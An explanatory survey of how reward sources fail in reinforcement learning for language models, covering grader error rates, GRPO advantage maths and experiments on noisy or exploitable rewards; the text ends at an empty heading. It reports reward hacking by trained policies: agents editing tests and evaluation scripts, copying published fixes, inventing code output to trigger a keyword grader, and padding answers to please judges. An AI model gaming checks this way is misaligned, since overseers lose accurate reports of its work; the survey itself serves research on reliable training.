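# How LLM judges, generative reward models, executable checkers and environment outcomes fail as reward sources

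## What is a reward source, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores for its own attempts at tasks, whereas earlier stages train it to imitate text. The model attempts a task, something assigns the attempt a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the reward source is whatever assigns the score.

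In the older form of this training, people chose between pairs of answers, and developers fitted a scoring model to those choices. Many developers have since turned to automatic checks of correctness, such as comparing a final answer with a key or running a program against tests. This approach is called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of grader errors in *Checking the Checkers* and collect evidence against the common assumption that such rewards are hard to game. They describe rule-based checkers that reject correct answers in unusual formats, unit tests that accept broken programs, and language-model judges that approve empty responses.

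### From a score to a change in the model

Much of this literature uses one algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 in their experiments), and the reward source gives each response $i$ a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes how far each response stands above or below its group, a quantity called the advantage:

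$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, every token of the response gets the same advantage, so all forty-one lines of a patch get the same credit even if only one is good and the other forty are pointless. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move token probabilities too far in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. GRPO's predecessor, PPO, needed a second network of about the policy's size to estimate the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group's average.

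Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a task, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and two of them pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is +2.65. The update therefore reinforces a pass more strongly when passes are rarer, whether or not the response deserved to pass. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this extra weight on groups where nearly all attempts get the same score among the biases of dividing by the standard deviation, and a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. When all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

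The assigned rewards are the formula's only information about quality. Gupta and Joshi conclude from this that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

### Four graders for one bug fix

An agent here is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code. Suppose it receives a repository and a report that the program crashes when a user saves a file with an accent in its name. The agent writes a patch, which a developer could reward in four ways.

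- An LLM judge is a general language model with a grading prompt. It receives the bug report and the patch, perhaps with a rubric (a list of criteria), and returns a verdict.
- A generative reward model is a critic that developers have trained to grade. It writes out a critique of the patch and then gives its verdict. The older discriminative reward model outputs a score with no written reasoning. In the usual recipe, annotators choose the better of two responses, and training fits the scores so that the difference between them, passed through a function that squashes it to between 0 and 1, predicts the choice.
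- An executable checker is a program, here a test suite. The Qwen team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describes how Alibaba's model developers build such tasks from merged code changes on GitHub. A pipeline separates the fix from its tests and rewinds the repository to before the fix. The tests must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code.
- An environment outcome is a reward that comes from what the agent's actions brought about, in this case whether the user keeps the fix or reverts it.

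Papers often use "verifier" for any automatic grader of correctness, whether program or model.

The categories overlap. If an agent that changes airline bookings is rewarded for leaving the booking database in the right state, the reward is an executable checker, because a program makes the comparison, but it is also an environment outcome, because the database records what the agent did to its environment. A test suite is similar, since it inspects the final state of a repository. Judges can also evaluate environment outcomes. The Qwen team has a script operate a generated web page in a live browser and gives a judge the recording. It uses another judge to label developers' replies (such as "no, revert it") as positive or negative. It helps to ask separately what evidence a grader has and what converts that evidence into a number. A user's decision to revert may be excellent evidence, but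 a judge can still mislabel it by misreading a sarcastic reply.

### What counts as an error

A reward is wrong when it differs from the intended reward, which is the score the designer would give with full knowledge of what they wanted. A false positive rewards a response that does not deserve it, such as a patch that stops a crash by silently skipping the save that caused it. A false negative withholds reward from a response that deserves it. For example, an agent may fix the bug properly but still fail because a test requires an exact error message that was not in the bug report.

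Gupta and Joshi write $r^*$ for the intended reward and $\tilde r$ for the assigned one, both 0 or 1, and define the two error rates as

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1).$$

Subtracting the false-positive and false-negative rates from one gives the Youden index $J$, which measures how much usable signal is left. The false-positive rate is easy to misread because it is a fraction of the wrong responses, not of the rewarded ones. If a policy solves 1% of its tasks and the grader passes 5% of wrong attempts, then 10,000 attempts yield at most 100 deserved rewards and about 495 undeserved ones, so most of the rewards go to wrong attempts.

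Error rates also don't show whether the errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi call an error random when it depends only on whether the response was right. Systematic errors follow something else about the response, for instance how it is laid out or whether it contains a certain word. Training can therefore teach a policy to set off a systematic error, say by including that word, but it can't teach the policy to set off a random one. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behavior.

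A specification error is a mistake in what the designer told the grader to check, so it can make the reward wrong even when the grader carries out the check perfectly. *The Verification Horizon* gives examples from bug-fixing data: tests that hard-code a typographical error as the expected output, tests of functionality unrelated to the described task, and instructions that point to a private Slack discussion. Formal proofs can have the same problem. The checker for the proof language Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement captures the intended problem. Whether a fault counts as a specification error depends on what one takes as the specification. If it is the bug report, a missing test is a fault in the grader, whereas if it is the list of behaviours to test, the same gap is a specification error.

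Reward hacking means raising the assigned reward without raising the intended reward. The Qwen team treats it as a special kind of false positive, one that the agent causes by exploiting a leak rather than by happening to find a gap in the tests. One of the team's examples, in which an agent finds the original fix on the internet and copies it, does not fit that description well. The patch is correct, so it should pass the tests, and a user would happily keep it. The reward is undeserved only if the designer meant to reward debugging, in which case the intended reward must cover the whole trajectory (the full record of actions and observations), not just the final patch. Similarly, in mathematics, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning.

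### Where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi locate four places in the training loop where errors get in.

The reference can be wrong or incomplete. In mathematics, the reference is the answer key. For a bug fix, it is the merged change and the tests that came with it, including any typos in those tests.

Extraction and configuration can also make a reward wrong. Code has to find the text that determines the reward, such as the final answer in a page of algebra, the patch in an agent's output, or the verdict in a judge's reply. A correct answer in an unexpected place can get zero. A checker configured to compare strings may also treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, even though they are equal.

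The grader itself can also be wrong. The test suite may not include a file name with an accent in it, or the judge may approve a patch because it comes with a confident explanation.

The last entry point is the agent's access to the files that determine its reward. An agent that can write to the test directory can change the tests, and one that can edit the evaluation script can get the reward without passing them. The Qwen team found both kinds of tampering in its agents' training trajectories. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, count tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the line between tampering and other reward hacking imprecise, because a reward function could in principle prohibit any tampering whose effects show up in the environment's state.

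The right fix depends on where the error enters. Using a stronger judge does not correct a wrong answer key, and correcting the key does not prevent an agent from editing the test directory.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a related scheme that sorts exploits into four levels. From lowest to highest, these are exploiting surface features such as length and flattery, fabricating reasoning, manipulating the judge, and rewriting tests and logs. They expect policies to move up the levels as they become more capable. The cases they collect make this plausible, but classifying cases cannot establish the order in which a given policy would discover the exploits.

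### Can an imperfect reward be safe to maximise?

The general worry is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The literature traces the law to a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Wang and colleagues describe how this happens with learned graders. Early in training, high scores go with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the grader's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

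Skalse and colleagues asked whether a designer could avoid this with a reward that is imperfect but harmless. Write $V(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy (the assigned reward) is hackable with respect to the intended reward if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{intended}}(\pi) > V_{\text{intended}}(\pi').$$

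Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the intended reward. Their main result is that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy avoids this only if it ranks every policy exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally.

The argument is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. Suppose two non-constant rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. A weighted coin toss between these two policies can match the value of any policy $\pi$ under either reward. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on the best policy that matches $\pi$ under the proxy, and $\beta$ the weight that matches it under the intended reward. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, a coin weighted halfway between them would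 have a higher value than $\pi$ under one reward and a lower value under the other, which contradicts the supposition. So the two weights are equal for every policy, and the two rewards give the same ranking. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies without such memory, and show that it still holds among only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

Finite sets of policies are an exception, because a harmless, informative proxy always exists for them. The paper's example is a robot that can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe. Rewarding only the attic is unsafe because cleaning it alone would then score higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

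Some citations overstate how clearly this result applies to language models. *The Verification Horizon* cites this line of work in calling reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation. The theorem shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but not that training will make that change. Skalse and colleagues state this limit, call their definition arguably too strict, and observed in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. The theorem also covers only sets of policies that have volume in the space of all policies. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts to continue, so the policies it can represent probably do not fill such a volume. For infinite sets without volume, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a harmless proxy exists and another where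 the same proxy fails.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) gives a definition closer to what a developer would worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, an agent that learns to fool the tests while fixing as many bugs as before is not reward hacking, though it is in the broader sense, where the assigned reward rises and the intended reward does not.

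### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

If every practical grader is a proxy, developers need a way to compare proxies. The Qwen team proposes three criteria. Scalability is whether the grader can produce its signal with few enough resources to be used in training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the grader's judgements remain reliable on varied and adversarial inputs, and as the policy optimized against them keeps improving.

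The team claims that most existing approaches meet only two of these criteria. Unit tests are cheap and relatively robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. LLM judges are cheap and can assess much more of what the user wants, but a policy can exploit them as it gets stronger. Review by human experts is faithful and robust, but far too expensive to run on every response.

These criteria correspond fairly well to the error types. Low faithfulness means specification errors that are present from the first step of training, while low robustness means exploitable errors that matter more once the policy finds them. The two-out-of-three pattern is a looser generalisation from the paper's introduction. The team did not measure it, and it is hard to reconcile with the same paper's account of stronger policies tampering with tests and retrieving published solutions. User feedback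 does not fit the pattern neatly either, because the team calls users the most faithful verifiers and relatively robust ones, and proposes to collect their reactions at large scale. But users rarely give a score, so a judge has to infer one from what they write, which introduces any errors the judge makes.

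## What does a wrong reward do to the model trained on it?

Random errors usually slow the model's progress towards right answers without stopping it. Systematic errors that the policy can trigger may train it to trigger them instead of answering correctly. The random case is easier to work out and gives a baseline for the rest.

### How much of the signal survives random errors

Suppose a grader's errors are random, with a fixed false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and false-negative rate $\rho^-$. The expected reward is then

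$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^* = \rho^+ + J\,r^*$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive this relation in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The constant $\rho^+$ is added to every response's expected reward, whatever the response's quality. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which contains the same constant, so it cancels. If a fraction $m$ of the group is right, the expected difference between a response's reward and the average is $J(r^*-m)$, which is $J$ times the difference under a perfect grader. Including each response's own reward in the average shrinks the expected update a little further (to 7/8 of its size in a group of eight) but doesn't change its direction.

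GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this. Noisy rewards are still zeros and ones, so their standard deviation does not shrink in proportion to $J$. The division therefore does not cancel the effect of the noise, whereas it would if noise multiplied every reward by $J$. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large groups the average advantage of right responses exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards.

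In the earlier example of eight attempts, two of them right, a perfect grader gives a gap in advantage of 2.31 between right and wrong responses. If the grader instead accepts every right response but also 70% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.3. On average it then rewards the two right responses and 4.2 of the six wrong ones, so about two-thirds of its rewards go to wrong responses. By the large-group formula, the gap falls to about 0.72. It is still positive because right responses are always rewarded and wrong ones only 70% of the time, and the difference adds up over many groups.

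A grader with the opposite fault, which never accepts a wrong response but rejects 70% of right ones, has the same $J$. It rewards an average of only 0.6 responses per group, all of them right. In 49% of groups (0.7 squared), it rejects both right responses, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

### Learning, drift and unlearning

Rad and colleagues turn this into a theory of training. They sort a policy's possible responses to a prompt into good and bad ones and follow $p$, the probability of a bad one. In the simplest version, with learning rate $\eta$,

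$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Everything on the right except $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. With a positive $J$ the policy gets steadily more accurate, with $J$ at zero it drifts, and with a negative $J$ it loses accuracy. The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ makes learning slow when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and a policy that never produces a right answer cannot start learning. Any positive $J$ leads to the same end point and a low $J$ only delays it, so the answer to the title's question is "rate, not fate". By the paper's estimate, training at $J = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps.

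Rad and colleagues tested the theory on about 10,000 Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, using GRPO with groups of eight, and randomly flipped the test results at rates they chose. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Held-out problems solved |
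|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The accuracies rank in the same order as $J$. In the last row, a grader only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed almost all of the model's ability. Some of that drop may come from the limit on response length. Rad and colleagues point out that their training software gives zero reward to responses that exceed the limit, and a deteriorating policy may write longer responses, which adds false negatives and lowers $J$ further.

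The experiment supports the claim that noise slows learning ("rate") better than the claim that noise doesn't change where learning ends ("not fate"). The runs stopped while the noisy policies were still behind the clean one, so they cannot show whether the gap would have closed, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about this. Even in the theory, the policies reach the same end point only without a penalty for drifting from a reference model. With that penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, which depends on $J$. Noisier rewards then leave the policy less accurate however long it trains.

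At equal $J$, the run with only false positives ended at 14.6% and the run with only false negatives at 16.0%. Rad and colleagues take this as a sign that false positives do more harm. The theory they cite in support predicts the opposite. Late in training, it has errors falling as $1/t^2$ without false negatives and as $1/t$ with them, which favours the run with only false positives.

Their equation does fit the result if applied to early training instead. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, $\sigma$ is about 0.44 in the false-positive run and 0.19 in the false-negative run, so the initial push towards right answers is about 2.3 times as strong in the false-negative run. (The same calculation for groups of eight gives an advantage of only about 25%, because so many groups get no reward at all.) No run got above 21% accuracy, so late training is hardly relevant. On this reading, false positives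 do more harm than false negatives when a policy is usually wrong, but the opposite could be true when it is usually right.

### Estimating J from published error counts

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Because the two rates have different denominators, $J$ is easy to miscalculate from published figures. Cai and colleagues used two graders to mark a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's answers to the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. A rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

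Cai and colleagues report these counts as "marginal rates", or shares of all 500 answers: 10.4% and 0% for the rule checker, and 16.2% and 33.6% for the model. Gupta and Joshi repeat the percentages without that label. Putting them directly into the formula gives a $J$ of 0.896 for the rule checker and 0.502 for the model, which makes the model look like a mediocre but usable grader.

If half of the 500 answers were right, the model would have accepted 169 right answers and 168 wrong ones. Its false negative rate would be 32.4%, its false positive rate 67.2%, and its $J$ 0.004. However many of the answers were right, the model's $J$ cannot exceed 0.04. The rule checker's $J$ would be 0.79 with an even split and cannot exceed 0.896.

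Cai and colleagues trained four small models with rule-based rewards and again with rewards from a language-model judge, and all four did better with the rules. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 25.2% to 41.1% with the rules but only to 29.6% with the judge. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B rose from 12.6% to 15.9% with the rules and fell to 8.7% with the judge. The other two models, both built on Qwen, also gained less from the judge.

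A $J$ near zero would predict little movement in either direction, so it doesn't explain the Qwen gains or the Llama loss very well. $J$ was calculated from a fixed set of answers, but a grader's error rates can change as the policy's answers change. The errors are also unlikely to be random. In one of the paper's examples, the verifier accepted a response that miscopied the sum and then kept repeating an empty answer box.

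### Where J stops predicting

Some policies can learn from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. On a flipped question, every update pushes the policy in the wrong direction, so it can only have improved by carrying over what it learned from the other 60%. The average $J$ is 0.2 at 40% flips and zero at 50%, where the policy learned nothing. Both results match the theory, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

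The effect also depends on whether the flips hit whole groups or individual responses. Gupta and Joshi cite results from Plesner and colleagues (2026), in which the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of a clean run when up to 15% of whole groups were flipped. Flipping only 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, although $J$ is higher in that case (0.8 against 0.7). The training recipe can also make a large difference. In a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in a setup without GRPO's usual clipping rule, and restoring the rule recovered about 6 points.

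Cai and colleagues found a more worrying failure when the noise depended on format. Their simulated grader accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in standard formats and 45% of those in unusual ones, such as an answer without a box around it. $J$ was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, both well above zero. A fixed function of the response text determined whether each reward was flipped, so the same response to the same question always got the same reward. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from an average of 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. The rewards still held plenty of information, since runs that corrected the gradient for the noise reached more than 31%.

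Noise can also damage abilities that the training task does not use. Cai and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on general benchmarks after noisy mathematics training (their default was 10% false positives and 20% false negatives). Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, while a model trained on clean rewards stayed at 73.9%. The two-way split into good and bad responses to a prompt does not account for side effects like this.

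### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The cleanest evidence on systematic errors comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on adding and subtracting decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. This task has exact answers, so they could start with a perfect grader, deliberately break it in various ways, and compare the reward the policy received with what the perfect grader would have given. When trained with the perfect grader, both models went from getting about 20% of sums right to about 90%.

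Random flips mostly delayed learning, as in the earlier studies, and so did systematic false negatives. When the grader rejected right answers containing a common formula marker, the policies stopped using the marker and then learned normally. When the grader rejected every answer in English, the delay was longer, but the policies still learned. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify the text. The false-negative rate started close to 100%, so $J$ started near zero, but the policies moved away from the kinds of answers that were wrongly rejected. They could do this only because the grader rewarded some alternative. A grader that rejects every answer to a whole class of questions gives the policy nothing to learn from on those questions.

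Systematic false positives were much worse. One broken grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 its false-positive rate was nearly 100%, and the model's accuracy levelled off below that of the run with a clean grader. Another broken grader accepted any response containing a chosen word, and final accuracy depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report 85.6% with a clean grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

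The responses show why the two words had different effects. A policy trained with "Certainly" as the keyword opened with the word and then did the arithmetic as usual. A policy trained with "python" wrote Python-like code, made up an output for it, and reported that number as its answer. At the start of training, doing the arithmetic gave the right answer only about a fifth of the time, while a response with the keyword always got the reward, so the policy learned to write the code instead of doing the arithmetic.

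Egashira and colleagues put this into a measure that they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, let $S_t$ be the set of sampled responses that contain it, and let $A^*$ be the advantage that a perfect grader would have given each response. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

A positive $C(t)$ means that responses with the trigger are better than average, and a negative $C(t)$ means that they are worse. When the experiment was repeated with a range of three-token phrases as triggers, the outcome depended on $C(t)$ and on how common the phrase was at the start. Common phrases led to collapse if $C(t)$ was negative and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive $C(t)$ spread along with the right answers and also produced a plateau, while those with a negative $C(t)$ died out before they could do harm.

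Gupta and Joshi describe one trigger that had no such effect, a false positive that fired only half the time. They attribute the policies' failure to exploit it to a low conditional advantage, but there may be a simpler explanation. When a trigger always works, right and wrong answers that contain it earn the same reward, so $J$ among those responses is zero and the policy gains nothing from getting the sum right. When a trigger works on only half of the wrong answers, $J$ among the responses that contain it is still 0.5, so the policy continues to gain from correct arithmetic.

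A grader's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how the trained policy will turn out. Egashira and colleagues took the grader that accepted close answers and removed one side of its tolerance, so that it accepted only errors above the true value or only errors below it. The new grader made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, yet the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. Their explanation is that a policy trained with a two-sided tolerance still aims at the true value, whereas a one-sided tolerance pushes it to overestimate or underestimate.

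They also tested whether occasional access to the perfect grader could fix training. Using it on one step in ten mostly fixed the plateaus. The "python" collapse continued at that frequency, only slightly more slowly, and stopped when the perfect grader scored every second step. In most of these runs, the policies kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty grader then rewarded every answer, so its steps gave no signal, and all further learning came from the perfect grader's steps. These results are encouraging for plateaus, but using a trusted grader for half of all steps is expensive, and outside arithmetic that grader would also make errors.

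The researchers planted these triggers in a toy task, but policies have also collapsed when trained with real language-model judges. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a general condition for when updates favour wrongly accepted responses over correct ones.

### Test suites with natural gaps

Ordinary test suites also accept wrong programs consistently, but the damage was much smaller in a study by Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. In one arm, the reward came from the benchmark's own tests, about three per task. In the other, it came from about a hundred extra tests per task, generated by another project. Both arms used the same model, tasks, random seeds and computing budget, and Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance.

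The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On held-out tasks, the policy trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the weak tests. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand.

Zhang audited all 2,821 cases in which the original tests accepted a program that the extra tests rejected. The program was definitely wrong in 47.57% of them, while many of the rest reflected quirks of the tests rather than real bugs. Many real bugs were therefore still rewarded, but the policy did not learn to produce more of them. Wrong programs received the same share of the rewards at the start of training as later, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. In the largest group of errors, all 55 programs were different and none showed signs of deliberate cheating. The main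 pattern also appeared in two other model families.

In both this study and the arithmetic one, errors recur whenever the same response appears. The likely difference is whether the same trick works on other problems. "Certainly" earns a reward on every sum, but a buggy program that passes three tests on one task is useless on the next, so training has no general habit to reinforce. Zhang describes the result as selection among mistakes the model already made, rather than learned exploitation. The study ran for 400 steps on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim beyond that scale. A more capable model might well find a trick that works across tasks, such as detecting when it is being tested.

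The tasks most prone to false rewards could be predicted before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with each task's false rewards during training. A developer could use such a check to decide which tests to repair first, although it doesn't measure how much harm the false rewards will do.

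### Answer keys that repeat a model's mistakes

An answer key can also contain wrong answers that a policy easily matches. Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones from a language model. The two available summaries disagree about which model produced them. Gupta and Joshi say it was the policy itself, while Egashira and colleagues say it was another model. Results worsened steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, and replacing all the labels lowered the MATH-500 score by 9.0 points. According to Egashira and colleagues, using random answers as labels caused a complete collapse, while plausible wrong answers only reduced the gains.

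It is surprising that training on wrong labels still produced gains. With a wrong key, the checker rejects the right answer every time, so the false-negative rate on that question is 100% and $J$ cannot be above zero. The theory of random errors then predicts drift or unlearning. Mislabelling explains a little of the discrepancy, since 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were actually correct. A plausible wrong answer may also come from mostly sound working, so rewarding it reinforces some good steps. Rewarding any matching answer also teaches the policy to put its answer where the checker reads it.

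### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Some models may improve almost regardless of the reward. Zhang cites work by Shao and colleagues (2025, not the team that introduced GRPO) in which random rewards produced large gains on MATH-500. The resulting dispute centred on Qwen2.5-Math. A random reward has a $J$ of zero, so on average it should not move the policy.

Zhang attributes the gains to a bias in GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far token probabilities can move but does not affect all tokens equally. If the rule allows changes of up to a fifth in either direction, a token with a probability of 90% cannot rise far enough to reach the upper limit, but the lower limit can stop its fall. Random pushes up and down then no longer cancel, and the policy drifts towards whatever it already tended to write.

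Clipping does not use the right answers, so the improvement must come from something already in the model. It could be a good method that the model used too rarely or, if the test problems were in its training data, memory of those problems. Zhang cites a separate critique by Wu and colleagues (2025), which lists such contamination as one reason reported gains can be too high. How well the model can do on new problems depends greatly on which explanation is right, but under either one the reward added no mathematical knowledge.

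This weakens any argument that a noisy grader was good enough because Qwen improved when trained with it. In Cai and colleagues' experiments with a language-model judge, the three models built on Qwen improved and the Llama model got worse. In Lv and colleagues' results, Qwen tolerated flips on 40% of questions, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. Both patterns are consistent with part of Qwen's apparent tolerance having nothing to do with the reward, but they don't prove it, because the models differ in many other ways.

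The problem affects some Qwen results less than others. Rad and colleagues' run at $J = 0$ amounts to a random-reward control, and it raised Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.6 points on Python problems, so most of the gain at higher $J$ in that setup probably came from the reward. A claim that a policy tolerates a faulty grader is hard to trust without a control like this on the same model and task, or at least a replication on another model family.

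## How do prompted language-model judges fail?

Developers can apply a prompted judge to almost any task by rewriting its prompt. The judge can fail by misapplying the grading standard, for example by approving an empty response. It can also fail while applying the standard correctly, if the standard leaves out something the designer cared about.

### From a prompt to a reward

When a reference answer exists, the judge only has to compare the policy's response with it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. The prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and the judge must reply YES or NO. A short program converts YES to a reward of 1 and NO to 0.

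Medical advice and other open-ended tasks have no single right answer, so developers often give the judge a rubric instead. Each question has its own list of weighted criteria, such as whether the response tells the user to see a doctor. The judge marks each criterion $k$ as met ($g_k = 1$) or unmet ($g_k = 0$), and the reward is the share of the total weight $w_k$ that the response earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

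Some rubrics also list faults, and a response earns points for avoiding each one. A judge can also compare two responses and choose the better one.

### Why the mistakes lean towards acceptance

Judges usually make more wrong approvals than wrong rejections. The language-model verifier in Cai and colleagues' experiments made about twice as many. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern when they compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrongly accepted a criterion in 10.3% of its medical judgments and wrongly rejected one in 6.8%. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%.

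These percentages are shares of all judgments, so they don't show how lenient the judge is. The responses came from an untrained policy that met only about 30% of the rubric by weight, so the judge had far more chances to accept wrongly than to reject wrongly. By that estimate, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 15% of the unmet medical criteria and rejected about 23% of the met ones, so it was if anything too strict. In science it accepted about 28% of the unmet criteria and rejected about 15% of the met ones, so it did lean towards acceptance there. Gupta and Joshi also report a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Leniency is common among model-based graders, but it varies with the grader and the subject.

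The mistakes themselves suggest why judges over-accept. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits from their training runs into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when the response had only implied it or had left out the supporting reason.
- In 29.4%, the response was on the right topic but did not make the required claim.

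In all three groups, the response contains something close to what the criterion requires, and the judge accepts it. A weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as a strong one, but they were divided among the groups in nearly the same proportions. This breakdown relies on language models to explain the mistakes and sort them. The prompt for the explanations also assumed that the training judge had been fooled, so it did not allow for cases where the stronger models were wrong.

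### Order, length, style and family

When a judge compares two responses, their order can change the verdict. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Peiyi Wang and colleagues that found this effect to be significant. They also cite a 2025 study by Qian Wang and colleagues in which a short phrase imitating hesitation, placed between the two responses, made reasoning models more likely to prefer the second. A common remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and average the results. Order bias does not arise when the judge grades one response at a time.

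Length bias is harder to isolate because a longer response often covers more of the rubric. In one of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers to the same question also tended to meet more of the criteria that asked for particular content (correlation 0.53). Some of this growth comes from the rubric, but the judge also affects it. With the same questions and rubrics, medical responses grew 4.1-fold under a weak judge and 2.8-fold under a strong one, while science responses grew 2.4-fold and 1.6-fold, respectively.

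Fluent wording can also raise a response's score above what its content deserves. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with a process reward model, which is trained to score individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the trained policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. That grader was not a prompted judge, but the result suggests how much reward can depend on wording.

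Judges may also prefer text from their own model family. This bias is hard to measure because a model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) examines this problem. During training, the bias matters most when the policy and the judge come from the same family, as they often do when a developer uses its own models for both.

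### Empty answers that pass

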